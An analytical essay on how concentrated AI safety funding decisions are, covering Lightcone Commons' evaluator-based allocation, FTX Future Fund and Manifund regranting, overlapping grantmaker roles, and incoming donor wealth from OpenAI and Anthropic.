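Lightcone Commons tries to keep the S-process without the parts that overwhelmed its judges. It uses "funder" for any person or organisation that brings money. Its evaluators can stick to subjects they know and ignore the other applications. Nobody has to attend meetings, and applicants don't need a Speculator's approval first. It has no tracks and gives matching pledges no special treatment.

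Evaluators submit a *funding order*, a ranked plan for spending whatever money they get. An evaluator might fund project Alpha until another dollar for Alpha does no more good than a dollar for Beta, then fund both until another dollar for either does no more good than a dollar for Gamma. Funders make a similar list, but they can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder can let one evaluator, Alice, allocate the first $1 million, split the next $1 million between Alice and a second evaluator, Bob, and reserve $200,000 for a laboratory the funder knows personally.

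Habryka (2026) estimates in *Lightcone Commons* that a funder who brings their own evaluator could finish in two or three hours. A funder who has to find an evaluator they trust would need about ten hours to read evaluations and watch debates, and one who picks projects directly would need about 50. Most rich people are short of time, so these estimates suggest that most of the money will follow evaluators' recommendations, even though every funder is free to ignore them.

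Funders see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can leave at any point until they lock in their final amounts. If one funder changes a budget, the others can respond, and a round normally closes only when every funder has approved their own grants. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars any funder who doesn't.

No funder can block another's grant, but the platform lets funders restrict how their own money is used, so a donor can rule out a type of organisation. This could matter for Moskovitz, who complained in 2024 about having to answer for too many unusual grants. If he refused to fund a project on Lightcone Commons, he would withhold only his own contribution, and any other funder could still cover the full amount.

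### Splitting the bill

Donors who like the same project each have a reason to let others fund it first, because they can then spend their own money on projects only they like. As a result, good projects can be underfunded while several willing donors wait for one another. This problem could arise between Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have often supported the same groups.

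Lightcone Commons deals with this by dividing the cost of a shared project in proportion to each funder's total budget for the round, as its article *The commons without the tragedy* explains. If one funder is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, and both want a project to get $300,000, the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000.

The rule also works when the funders disagree about the amount. Suppose the larger funder wants the project to have $150,000 and the smaller one wants it to have $300,000. They share the first $150,000, at $100,000 and $50,000, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $150,000 alone. A project can still receive more than the larger funder wants it to have if another funder is more enthusiastic, as Ana's theory project did.

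Evaluators who recommend the same project split its cost according to how much money each has to direct. Each evaluator therefore pays only part of the cost of a popular project and has more left for projects that the others don't recommend. Habryka advises evaluators to rank more projects than they expect to have money for, because their budgets will cover more than they think.

Funders can still be tempted to cheat under this rule. In the first example, the larger funder could save $200,000 by leaving the project off their list and letting the other funder pay for all of it. Habryka calls the method *good enough* rather than perfect. Other participants can see most of what a funder's evaluators have written, so a funder who repeatedly doesn't fund work their own evaluators praise would look suspicious.

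A grantee can receive money from several donors through one application. If all eight first-round funders supported a project in proportion to their pledges, its effective number of donors would be about 4, a better spread than most groups could get by writing eight applications. But the project could still lose all eight donors at once if they were following the same evaluator.

### Evaluators' pay and who chooses them

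Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, though Habryka charges large donors less. Lightcone Commons keeps 3%, and evaluators get 2% of the money they direct. At the full rate, an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. Habryka expects newcomers to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, plus 20 to 30 hours on each round. For 75 hours of work, $100,000 is more than $1,300 an hour. An evaluator who works the same hours but attracts only $200,000 earns $4,000, or about $53 an hour.

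The fee could attract able people who would never take a full-time job at a foundation, which would help a field with a severe shortage of grantmakers. The fee also gives evaluators a financial reason to please the richest funders. An evaluator whose unpopular view is shared by only one donor of modest means will earn little, even if their grants turn out to be excellent. Habryka's solution is to let funders read the evaluators' arguments and watch them debate, so funders may notice if an evaluator is flattering them.

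Extra judges help an unusual idea only if they think independently, and discussion can make them less independent. SFF's recommenders meet and revise their curves after hearing each other. Lightcone Commons makes discussion optional but encourages evaluators to share their work, and Habryka expects funders to send less money to evaluators who never talk to anyone. Discussion corrects mistakes, such as enthusiasm for a worthless project, but it can also persuade a good project's only supporter to give up on it.

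Habryka has a lot of influence over the evaluators' range of opinion because he personally selects all of them except those a funder brings in. His launch list had seven confirmed names, including himself, Mowshowitz, and Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He also named ten people he hoped to recruit, among them researchers from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research and a former programme director at Coefficient Giving. If he recruits mainly people who already respect his judgement, the 15 evaluators confirmed by November may have only as wide a range of opinion as five people would.

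His staff also read every application first and give it between one and five stars. Evaluators are free to ignore the stars, but with hundreds or thousands of applications, many will start with the highest-rated ones. They may therefore overlook an application that the staff gave one star, even if all of them would have rated it higher. One reader of the launch post asked whether the staff's criteria would influence where the money went.

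The platform offers ways around the screening. Evaluators can recommend projects that never applied, and funders can give chosen people budgets for immediate grants. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from other funders, and outside programmes can use it to find applicants. For example, the research nonprofit Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund whose applicants also enter the main round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. One application may therefore reach people who would not have read an email from the researcher.

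### The first round and the money behind each evaluator

When Habryka announced the first round in July 2026, he expected it to give out between $15 million and $25 million. Eight funders had tentatively offered a total of about $24.3 million:

| Funder | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave as much |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| First anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
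| Second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

The other seven offers totaled more than $14 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition. Tallinn's share was 41%, and the effective number of funders was 4.0, compared with 1 in SFF's 2025 round and 2.0 in its main round for 2026. The true number of independent sources was slightly lower because Caleb Parikh headed both funds on the list.

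Lightcone Commons had decided on the first round's grants by mid-November. The round was probably much larger than the July offers. Manifund forecast that the platform would give $45 million to AI safety in 2026, and the second round isn't due to finish until January 2027. Unless the forecast includes money for later rounds, the first round was about twice as big as Habryka had expected.

The share of the money that followed each evaluator matters most for decision concentration, but none of these totals shows it. If funders had divided the July offers equally among 15 evaluators, the effective number of deciders would have been 15. If Tallinn and Moskovitz had instead put all their money behind the same evaluator, that person would have directed 62% of the total, and the effective number could not have exceeded 2.6, however the other funders divided their money.

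The real distribution probably lies well between these extremes. Tallinn has spent years dividing his money among people who disagree, and the two funds could follow the person who heads them, who is also an evaluator. But funders who spend ten hours choosing whom to trust will tend to choose people they have already heard of, and the 2% fee lets the most popular evaluators spend more time making their case in the next round. SFF's results show how far budgets can diverge even with one donor and a planned split.

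Outsiders could work out part of the answer from voluntary disclosures. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, funders may publish their grants, and evaluators may publish their funding order and how much of each recommendation the round funded. If the three or four best-known evaluators did this, anyone could add up the money granted on their recommendations. The totals would have to account for overlap, because a $300,000 grant recommended by two evaluators might otherwise be counted in full for each.

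A funder who wants the platform to add decision-makers as well as donors can bring in their own evaluator, someone who works on a neglected subject and whom Habryka would not have thought to invite. This does more than choosing an unfashionable evaluator from the list. Other funders can also read the new evaluator's notes and may decide to follow them.

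## Regranting: the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

Unlike an evaluator on Lightcone Commons, a regrantor gets a budget in advance and decides alone how to spend it. In *regranting*, the funder checks each grant for legal problems, conflicts of interest and serious harm, but mostly lets the regrantor judge whether the grant is a good idea.

The FTX Future Fund ran the largest trial of regranting. It opened in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was one of its main areas. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave most of the money, and three colleagues who ran the exchange with him made major contributions, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. The fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year.

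### A hundred regrantors and a small staff

The fund began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by early April. Their budgets ran from $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly towards the lower end, and lasted about six months. Staff found some regrantors through their own networks and invited applications from the public. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* asked for people with ideas the staff would probably miss, and favoured those without easy access to money. The staff were less likely to approve grants to organisations that similar funders already supported. They paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, and did not publish the regrantors' names.

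The staff usually approved a grant within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, which let him choose the work over a pending law firm offer.

Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported what the fund had granted by the middle of June:

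| Who chose the grants | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff, from their own search | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

The staff still decided where about three-quarters of the money went. If they count as one decider, the effective number of deciders for the whole fund was at most 1.7, even with more than 100 regrantors. Regrantors had much more influence in AI, where they directed slightly over half of the money. The effective number of deciders in AI could have been as high as 4.4.

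More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million.

Most of the regrants went to projects the staff wouldn't otherwise have known about. The staff also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by dollar value, without deferring to the regrantor. The rest, about $6 million, went to work they might have turned down. On these figures, the regrantors did much more to find projects than to override the staff's judgment.

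That $6 million may still have covered many projects. The 157 regrants below $500,000 totalled only about $9 million, so the staff could have doubted most of them and still reported 80%. They were also evaluating a programme they had designed, a few months after it began.

The fund had recruited more than 50 other people who could recommend grants but had no budgets, and it partly randomised who got a budget. Comparing the two groups might have been a better test of whether people fund different things when they control a budget. The staff planned a systematic review once the trial ended in October.

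### What grantees lost when FTX failed

ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reported that regrantors had promised more than $50 million by September. Fortune (2022) reported a total of $160 million. Regrants made up 31% of the fund's commitments if that total includes them, and 24% if it covers only the staff's grants.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that it probably wouldn't honour its commitments. Every regrantor lost their budget at once. The fund had four major donors, but their fortunes all depended on the same company, so having several donors gave grantees no protection.

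*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a PhD at Cambridge on the promise of $158,000 from the fund. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until the end of January to find another source, and he left on 1 February.

People who had already received grants risked having to return them, because Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money and the bankruptcy estate could try to recover what FTX had given away. Payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy were the easiest to reclaim, but the estate also had two years to file claims over older ones. Batycka's *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried's fraud revelation* reports that Effective Ventures, a British charity, agreed to repay all $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. *The FTX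 bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the threat to most small grantees ended only when the American deadline passed in November 2024.

A freelance researcher who had received $33,000 in regrants recalls in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that stopping the work was "just another Tuesday", because she had savings and other clients. But she knew someone who had quit a job and moved countries expecting the money to continue. An ordinary donor who loses interest does less damage than FTX's collapse did, because grantees lose future income but don't have to repay what they have already spent.

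The collapse also concentrated funding decisions. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and community-building to apply. It said it would apply its usual standard, which it expected to raise, and might reject a sizeable fraction of them. Projects that once needed to convince only one of more than 100 regrantors now had to convince a single central staff. Open Philanthropy later reported giving $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, not counting its grants to organisations.

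### Manifund's smaller programme

Manifold, a forecasting company, received $1 million through one of the Future Fund's regrants. Austin Chen, formerly of Manifold, founded Manifund in 2023, and it has run a regranting programme every year since.

Manifund moved about $6 million in 2025, but regrantors directed only about $2 million of that. The rest came from donors who chose projects on the platform themselves and from other funders, such as AISTOF, that use Manifund to make payments. The $2 million was about a third of 1% of the AI safety funding in Manifund's own table for that year, so the number of regrantors barely affects how concentrated funding decisions are across the field.

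Manifund raised $2.25 million for the 2025 programme and gave each regrantor at least $100,000. It looks for donors who can give $50,000 or more a year but don't have time to learn the field. They can support the whole programme, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust or nominate a new regrantor. Manifund asks them for an extra 5% to cover its costs. The announcement doesn't include the number of donors behind the $2.25 million, so it is unclear how much the programme depends on any one of them.

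Money can reach a grantee less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants, averaging under $14,000, for the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind directed about 23% of the money, and Joel Becker, who worked at the testing organisation METR, directed about 18%. Fourteen people made at least one grant, but because some directed much more money than others, the effective number of deciders was about 8.

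Manifund ideally wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the job. If 13 regrantors each did exactly that, they directed about $2,000 per hour of work, compared with roughly $175,000 for SFF's recommenders in 2026. They therefore have time to talk to an applicant at length about a very small grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. That seems likely if a new regrantor already knows a few neglected people, but the argument is weaker for giving the same regrantor a second or third $100,000.

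For 2026, Manifund sought between $2 million and $5 million. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, plus additional money for those who did well. The starting budgets alone would make the effective number of deciders about 25. Manifund also hoped that employees of AI companies would fund part of their own regranting budgets, which would add both donors and deciders.

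### Do regrantors fund different things?

Manifund's regrantors mostly come from the same professional circle. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* names people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, former grantees, a grantmaker at Macroscopic, and Chen's wife, an early Manifund engineer who helped fund one of its most successful grantees. Manifund acknowledges that its past grants leaned towards technical work and that the list needs more people from other fields, countries and age groups.

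Regrantors in the same circle also follow each other's funding decisions. The research group Timaeus got its first money from Manifund in 2023. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave first, and two other regrantors then added money because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. In the 2025 cycle, almost two-thirds of the regranted money went to projects that at least two regrantors supported.

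But a regrantor's personal network may matter less than critics assume. Becker expected his wide network to be an advantage, but he reported in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that only one of his grants had come from asking people he knew for recommendations. Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund, including researchers no regrantor has met.

Nobody has published a comparison of Manifund's or the Future Fund's regrants with the grants of larger funders. A good comparison would need to show which projects the larger funders had rejected or never considered, and funders rarely disclose this. The archived public lists of the Future Fund's grants may also be incomplete.

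The individual grants suggest that regrantors' choices only partly overlap with those of central grantmakers. Manifund's largest recipient in the 2025 cycle was Forethought, which received $365,000 from five regrantors and also had endorsements from Coefficient and Longview. A central staff could easily have made that grant. But regrantors also gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, and one of them, Lauren Mangla, wrote that Lightcone had a harder time getting money from "the usual suspects". Another $100,000 went to a feature film about humanity gradually losing its influence to AI, and Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship that he thought other funders had overlooked.

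Manifund prefers to point to grantees that later attracted much more money. Timaeus, for example, merged with Resolution, which has $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that if its $143,000 had bought a stake in Timaeus, the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its regrantors have given away in total. This is weak evidence of value, since Manifund picked the example after Timaeus succeeded and most of the $160 million is for work that Timaeus didn't start. It is even weaker evidence of diversity, because when Coefficient's staff later fund the same grantee, the regrantor was early but liked the same thing they did.

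Becker's $7,200 grant to Robert Long is a better example. It paid for five weeks of research in 2023 on whether AI systems might be conscious. At the time, Long was unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with his experiments. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Becker made the grant a year before Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds.

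### Conflicts of interest in public

Regrantors are useful because they know people a central staff doesn't, but this also means that they will sometimes fund their friends, students and collaborators. Manifund partly encourages this. It would rather see Hubinger fund his own mentees from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, than MATS itself, because the mentees are less visible to other funders. In May 2026, Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which seems from its title to belong to his own group of mentees.

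A mentor knows better than almost anyone whether a student's project deserves more money, but may also want to fund it for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as helping someone they like or sharing credit for the results. Several people have been both regrantors and grantees, so members of a small group can fund each other's work without anyone intending to return a favour.

Manifund addresses this by publishing the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasoning. When Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, she disclosed that her employer was working with it, and another regrantor added a conflict-of-interest note to a grant to Lightcone. Donors who find such a grant suspicious can read the explanation and fund a different regrantor next year. The Future Fund screened for conflicts too, but outsiders couldn't check its screening because they didn't know who the regrantors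 were.

Public records make a bad grant easier to spot than an unfair choice. They show that a mentor funded a student, but not whether a stranger the mentor never heard of had a better project. Some contributions on Manifund's dashboard, including one of $30,000, also have no explanation. Some legitimate grants are unsuitable for publication, and Manifund recommends that regrantors take these to other funders. A regrantor who wants to support a sensitive project may therefore have to persuade the kind of central staff that regranting was meant to bypass.

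## People who advise or decide for several funders

An applicant who moves on to a second funder may find one of the first funder's judges there. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka as saying he has helped distribute more than $150 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Habryka didn't decide where all of that money went. According to *Lightcone Commons*, more than $100 million went through software that he and his team helped build, mostly on other people's recommendations.

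Public records place several other people at more than one funder:

| Person | Roles and dates |
|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | SFF recommender (late 2020); LTFF manager (by May 2021, to at least April 2023); organiser of Lightspeed Grants (2023); ARM Fund associate (fund launched December 2023); founder and evaluator, Lightcone Commons (from July 2026) |
| Asya Bergal | LTFF manager (from June 2020) and chair (from February 2021); Open Philanthropy (from April 2021) |
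| Max Daniel | EA Infrastructure Fund manager (from March 2021) and chair (from mid-2021); Open Philanthropy (from November 2022) |
| Caleb Parikh | Head of the LTFF and the ARM Fund, and Lightcone Commons evaluator (all in July 2026) |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SFF recommender (four rounds between 2021 and 2026); Lightcone Commons evaluator (from July 2026) |
| JueYan Zhang | Manager of AISTOF (from September 2023); SFF Speculator (undated) |
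| Jona Glade | Chief executive of Astralis and Longview board member (both in March 2026) |
| Julian Hazell | Coefficient Giving (August 2023 to early 2026); Astralis (from 2026) |
| Ben Goldhaber | Future of Life Foundation (before April 2026); Coefficient Giving (from April 2026) |

### Two posts at once

Funders lose independence most directly when one person holds posts at two of them, because that person's opinion enters both funders' decisions. Habryka was one of six recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2020 H2 round (*SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020). By the following spring he was one of the LTFF's three regular managers, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), and the LTFF was asking SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that the LTFF received $675,000 of Jaan Tallinn's money through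 SFF. Habryka may have had no influence on that decision, but SFF was judging a fund run partly by one of its recent recommenders.

He still co-wrote the LTFF's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). In the summer of 2023 his organisation ran Lightspeed Grants, with Tallinn as the main donor. About five evaluators judged the applications. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* says they were chosen for their reasoning and for networks that included applicants and their references. The ARM Fund, which launched in December 2023 (ARM Fund, *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, 2023), grew out of the LTFF and at first had roughly the same staff. It also listed him as a program associate.

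Lightspeed was an attempt to limit the overlap. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Habryka's team described it as a kind of spinoff of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that would give Tallinn and other donors competing ways to distribute money. The team kept Lightspeed's evaluation completely separate from SFF's. The two groups of judges still liked some of the same projects, and SFF noted that its Speculators had already paid out some of the money that Lightspeed recommended.

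Funders that share an adviser may still hold different views. Habryka helped SFF build its process, but he told Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF had become too cautious. He said that in 2026 SFF blocked its Speculators from making fast grants to any advocacy organisation, which delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He said this decision "pushed me over the edge" and led him to start Lightcone Commons.

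Bergal already chaired the LTFF when she joined Open Philanthropy, and Daniel already chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community-building, when he joined. Claire Zabel supervised them both at Open Philanthropy. She also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. Researchers whom Open Philanthropy had not funded could still apply to the LTFF, but an Open Philanthropy employee chaired it.

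In August 2023 EA Funds and Open Philanthropy decided to separate. EA Funds hoped people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and wanted to be free to fund work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. The chairs would step down, and the head of EA Funds would meet a different board member. EA Funds expected to have trouble replacing the chairs, which helps explain why funders share people. The new rule against holding both jobs covered only chairs, so, as one reader pointed out, an ordinary fund manager could still work at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds did not treat the rule as a firm commitment.

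The overlap may also have reduced donations to EA Funds. A longtime donor replied that the two funds had looked like a "slush fund" for paying friends, though the donor admitted this impression might be out of date.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Mowshowitz in its Freedom Track, and he became a Lightcone Commons evaluator soon after working on SFF's 2026 round. He has also published guides for donors based on what he learned at SFF. If he misjudges a charity, it could lose support from SFF, Lightcone Commons and his readers.

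The same overlap matters less when many other people can approve funding. Schmidt Sciences' website lists Zhang as both AISTOF's manager and an SFF Speculator. If he dislikes a project, it has little chance at AISTOF, where he is the only full-time grantmaker. At SFF, the applicants can still seek support from about 40 other Speculators.

A shared board member is probably a weaker link between funders than a shared judge of proposals, since a director can approve a budget without reading any proposals. Longterm Wiki's *Astralis Foundation*, which preserves a copy of the foundation's staff page, lists Glade as the foundation's chief executive and a member of Longview's board. Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* names him as one of four directors of Longview's British company, whose board is separate from that of its American organisation.

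### When grantmakers change jobs

Julian Hazell left Coefficient Giving before he started at Astralis, so he was never judging the same application for both. He joined Coefficient Giving in August 2023, after working at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Giving What We Can, according to Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell*. A grantmaker who moves to another funder brings contacts, standards and knowledge of what has failed. The new funder learns faster but may start looking for the same kinds of projects as the old one.

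A grantmaker who moves to another funder can also help projects that the first funder missed. At Astralis, Hazell can use money from a different set of donors to fund the kind of proposal that Coefficient's staff had no time to assess. He may judge proposals the same way as before, but the limits on the money are different.

Ben Goldhaber moved from a grantee to a funder. He started new organisations at the Future of Life Foundation and expanded a research hub at FAR.AI before joining Coefficient in April 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ben Goldhaber*. He knows one of Coefficient's grantees from working there, and may find it harder than an outsider would to turn that grantee down.

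By the autumn of 2026 Hazell was helping two funders at once. He and Oscar Delaney drafted *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that Astralis Foundation ran with Macroscopic Ventures. Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore, which won't build the most advanced AI but can influence it through chip supply chains, diplomacy or independent testing. The call offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and closed on 23 October.

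The call names six advisers. Markus Anderljung and Robert Trager work at GovAI, according to GovAI's *Team*. Max Negele is a founder-in-residence at Forethought and previously co-founded a nonprofit that advised donors on AI policy, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Maximilian Negele*. Anton Leicht studies middle powers as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. The other two are Lucía Velasco and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

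Including Hazell, three of the eight people named in the call have worked at GovAI. Such overlap is hard to avoid on a narrow subject, because the people best able to judge applications often work for the organisations most likely to apply. But the advisers come from outside the two funders, and may know of projects that Hazell and Delaney would have missed.

As with the nuclear consortium, a rejection applies to every funder behind the call. Astralis and Macroscopic could each still fund the project separately, but neither has much reason to investigate it again so soon.

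Macroscopic also appears with Longview Philanthropy and The Navigation Fund on the call about digital minds. Two joint calls and Glade's board seat therefore link Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. Manifund's forecasts for the three add up to $400 million in 2026. The AI safety total is probably lower, because Macroscopic's *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance* describes up to $100 million in grants and investments that also cover animal welfare and other long-term risks.

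In the extreme case where the three funders always agreed, they would count as one decider. The effective number of deciders across Manifund's table would fall only from 3.0 to 2.8, because Coefficient's billion dollars dominates the calculation. For a researcher whom Coefficient has already rejected, only the other funders count, and their effective number would fall from 5.5 to 3.1. The real effect must be smaller, since the three share two calls and a director but make most of their grants separately.

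### Conversations between grantmakers

Two funders can influence each other without sharing any staff. Hazell says a normal part of a grantmaker's job is talking to grantmakers at other funders so they can advise each other on grants. Funders also refer applicants to other funders. In 2021, for example, the LTFF referred two grants worth $120,000 to private funders.

Advice of this kind does little harm to independence if both grantmakers study the project before comparing notes, and each may correct the other's mistakes. But if one asks "Is this person any good?" before reading the proposal, the other's answer may decide whether anyone reads it. The applicant is unlikely to hear about the conversation and can't reply to it.

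Grantmakers can defer to a funder they haven't consulted. Habryka expects new donors to discover that advisers hold back a grant because "another funder would be angry at you if you made this grant". He was promoting a rival system at the time and gave no example. If he is right, one funder's dislikes limit what another funder supports, though no record would show the link.

### Paying into another funder's pot

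When one funder gives money to another, more people can be involved in deciding how to spend it, but the money still comes from the same source. Tallinn's $675,000 grant let the LTFF's managers choose projects that SFF's recommenders might never have seen. But managers who wanted another grant also had a reason to keep Tallinn and his recommenders happy.

Open Philanthropy tried to weaken this pressure when it separated from EA Funds. It replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match, paying $2 for every $1 that others gave to the LTFF or the EA Infrastructure Fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. A fund that reached the limit would have received $5.25 million, two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. Funding was still concentrated, but the LTFF's share of the match depended on what other donors thought of the fund. Zabel wrote that people should not read the match as a strong endorsement by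 Open Philanthropy.

When Open Philanthropy offered to match donations to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund, it excluded gifts from other very large funders because it didn't want the funds to depend on the existing major donors. By late December 2023, the LTFF had used up its match, but the EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, so the fund with fewer outside supporters got much less from the same offer.

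Paying another funder's running costs, as Coefficient has done for Longview, creates a different kind of dependence. Longview's donors still decide where their own money goes, but Longview might have to cut staff if Coefficient stopped paying.

Several donors can also pool money in one fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, worth over $10 million, has received money from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations, as well as from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An outside institute managed the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, took over management.

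### How many independent judges ten judges are worth

A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much shared opinions matter. If *n* equally reliable judges score a project and the average correlation between their judgements is *r*, their average score is as reliable as the average from this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance as the actual group's average. If a single judge's error has variance *v*, averaging the judgments of *n* independent judges reduces it to *v*/*n*. When the judges tend to make the same errors, less of the error cancels, and the variance is *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*, where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors.

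Ten judges count as about 5.3 independent judges if *r* is 0.1, and as 1.8 if *r* is 0.5. Adding 90 more judges with a correlation of 0.5 would raise the count only from 1.8 to 2.0, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. If the ten judges had equal budgets, the effective number of deciders would be ten regardless of *r*.

The formula describes averaged judgements, so it is only an illustration for AI safety grants. At SFF or Manifund, one enthusiast can be enough to get a project funded. Suppose ten judges each have a one-in-ten chance of liking an idea, but half the time they all copy a single opinion and otherwise they judge independently. Their correlation is 0.5, and the chance that at least one likes the idea is about 38%. That is well below the 65% for ten fully independent judges, but well above the 17% for 1.8 independent judges, the equivalent number under the formula.

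Nobody has published a measurement of *r* for AI safety funders. SFF and Lightcone Commons could estimate it for their own judges, since they already have each judge's rankings. Agreement on an excellent project is not a problem, so they would still need to separate shared mistakes from shared good judgment, perhaps by checking years later how the projects turned out.

Mowshowitz worries that large regranting organisations make "correlated mistakes", and he hopes Lightcone Commons will do better. But at least four of the seven evaluators on its launch list (Habryka, Mowshowitz, Parikh and Nate Soares) had already judged grants for SFF or the LTFF. These four may disagree about a lot, as Habryka and SFF do, but an applicant they all disliked in an earlier round has less reason to expect a fresh assessment.

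### Warnings about bad actors, and mistaken warnings

Having the same person evaluate grants for several funders saves work. Mowshowitz had already evaluated many of the applicants before SFF's 2026 round, and a newcomer would have needed many more hours to learn as much about them. Someone who works for two funders can also warn one about an applicant who misled the other.

Suppose each of three funders has a 50% chance of spotting a dishonest applicant. If they never talk, the applicant has an 87.5% chance of getting money from at least one of them. If any suspicion reaches all three and they act on it, the chance falls to 12.5%.

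The same warnings can do serious harm to honest people. If each of three funders has a 5% chance of wrongly distrusting an honest applicant and keeps its suspicions private, the chance that all three reject the applicant for this reason is about 1 in 8,000. If they share every suspicion and act on it, that rises to 14%. Grantmakers could avoid much of this harm by passing on facts that others can check, such as a missing report or a false claim about a budget, and keeping their general impressions to themselves.

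Conflict-of-interest rules don't remove the problem, because many cover a grantmaker's ties to an applicant, such as a mentor funding a student. EA Funds' rule about its chairs is unusual because it covers ties between funders. Lightcone Commons relies more on openness within the platform. By default, funders and evaluators can see who the evaluators are and how they rank projects, but evaluators may use pseudonyms and keep their written reasons private. If a funder brings in an evaluator it already employs, Habryka suggests waiving the 2% fee or paying it to the evaluator's employer.

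These rules still allowed Parikh to evaluate applications while heading two funds that had together offered about $4 million. If he rated a project poorly, it could miss out on that money and on support from any other funder who followed him. But he had no veto, so anyone else could still fund it.

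## New donors from OpenAI and Anthropic and who will advise them

Most AI safety funding so far has come from older technology fortunes, such as Moskovitz's from Facebook and Tallinn's from Skype. Much of the future funding will come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products the field is trying to make safe. In September 2026, Berger projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies went public, as Stan reported. That figure covers all causes, but it is more than 20 times what Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026.

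Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share. The table values its shares at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November, using figures from Canelakes' *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The figure for the OpenAI Foundation's assets comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

| Source | Value | What has happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
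| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million granted in 2025, much more in 2026 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for giving it away |
| Pledges by Anthropic employees | About $21 billion | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | About $49 billion | Paid in shares, alongside the employees' gifts |
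| Pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders | About $118 billion | Not legally binding |

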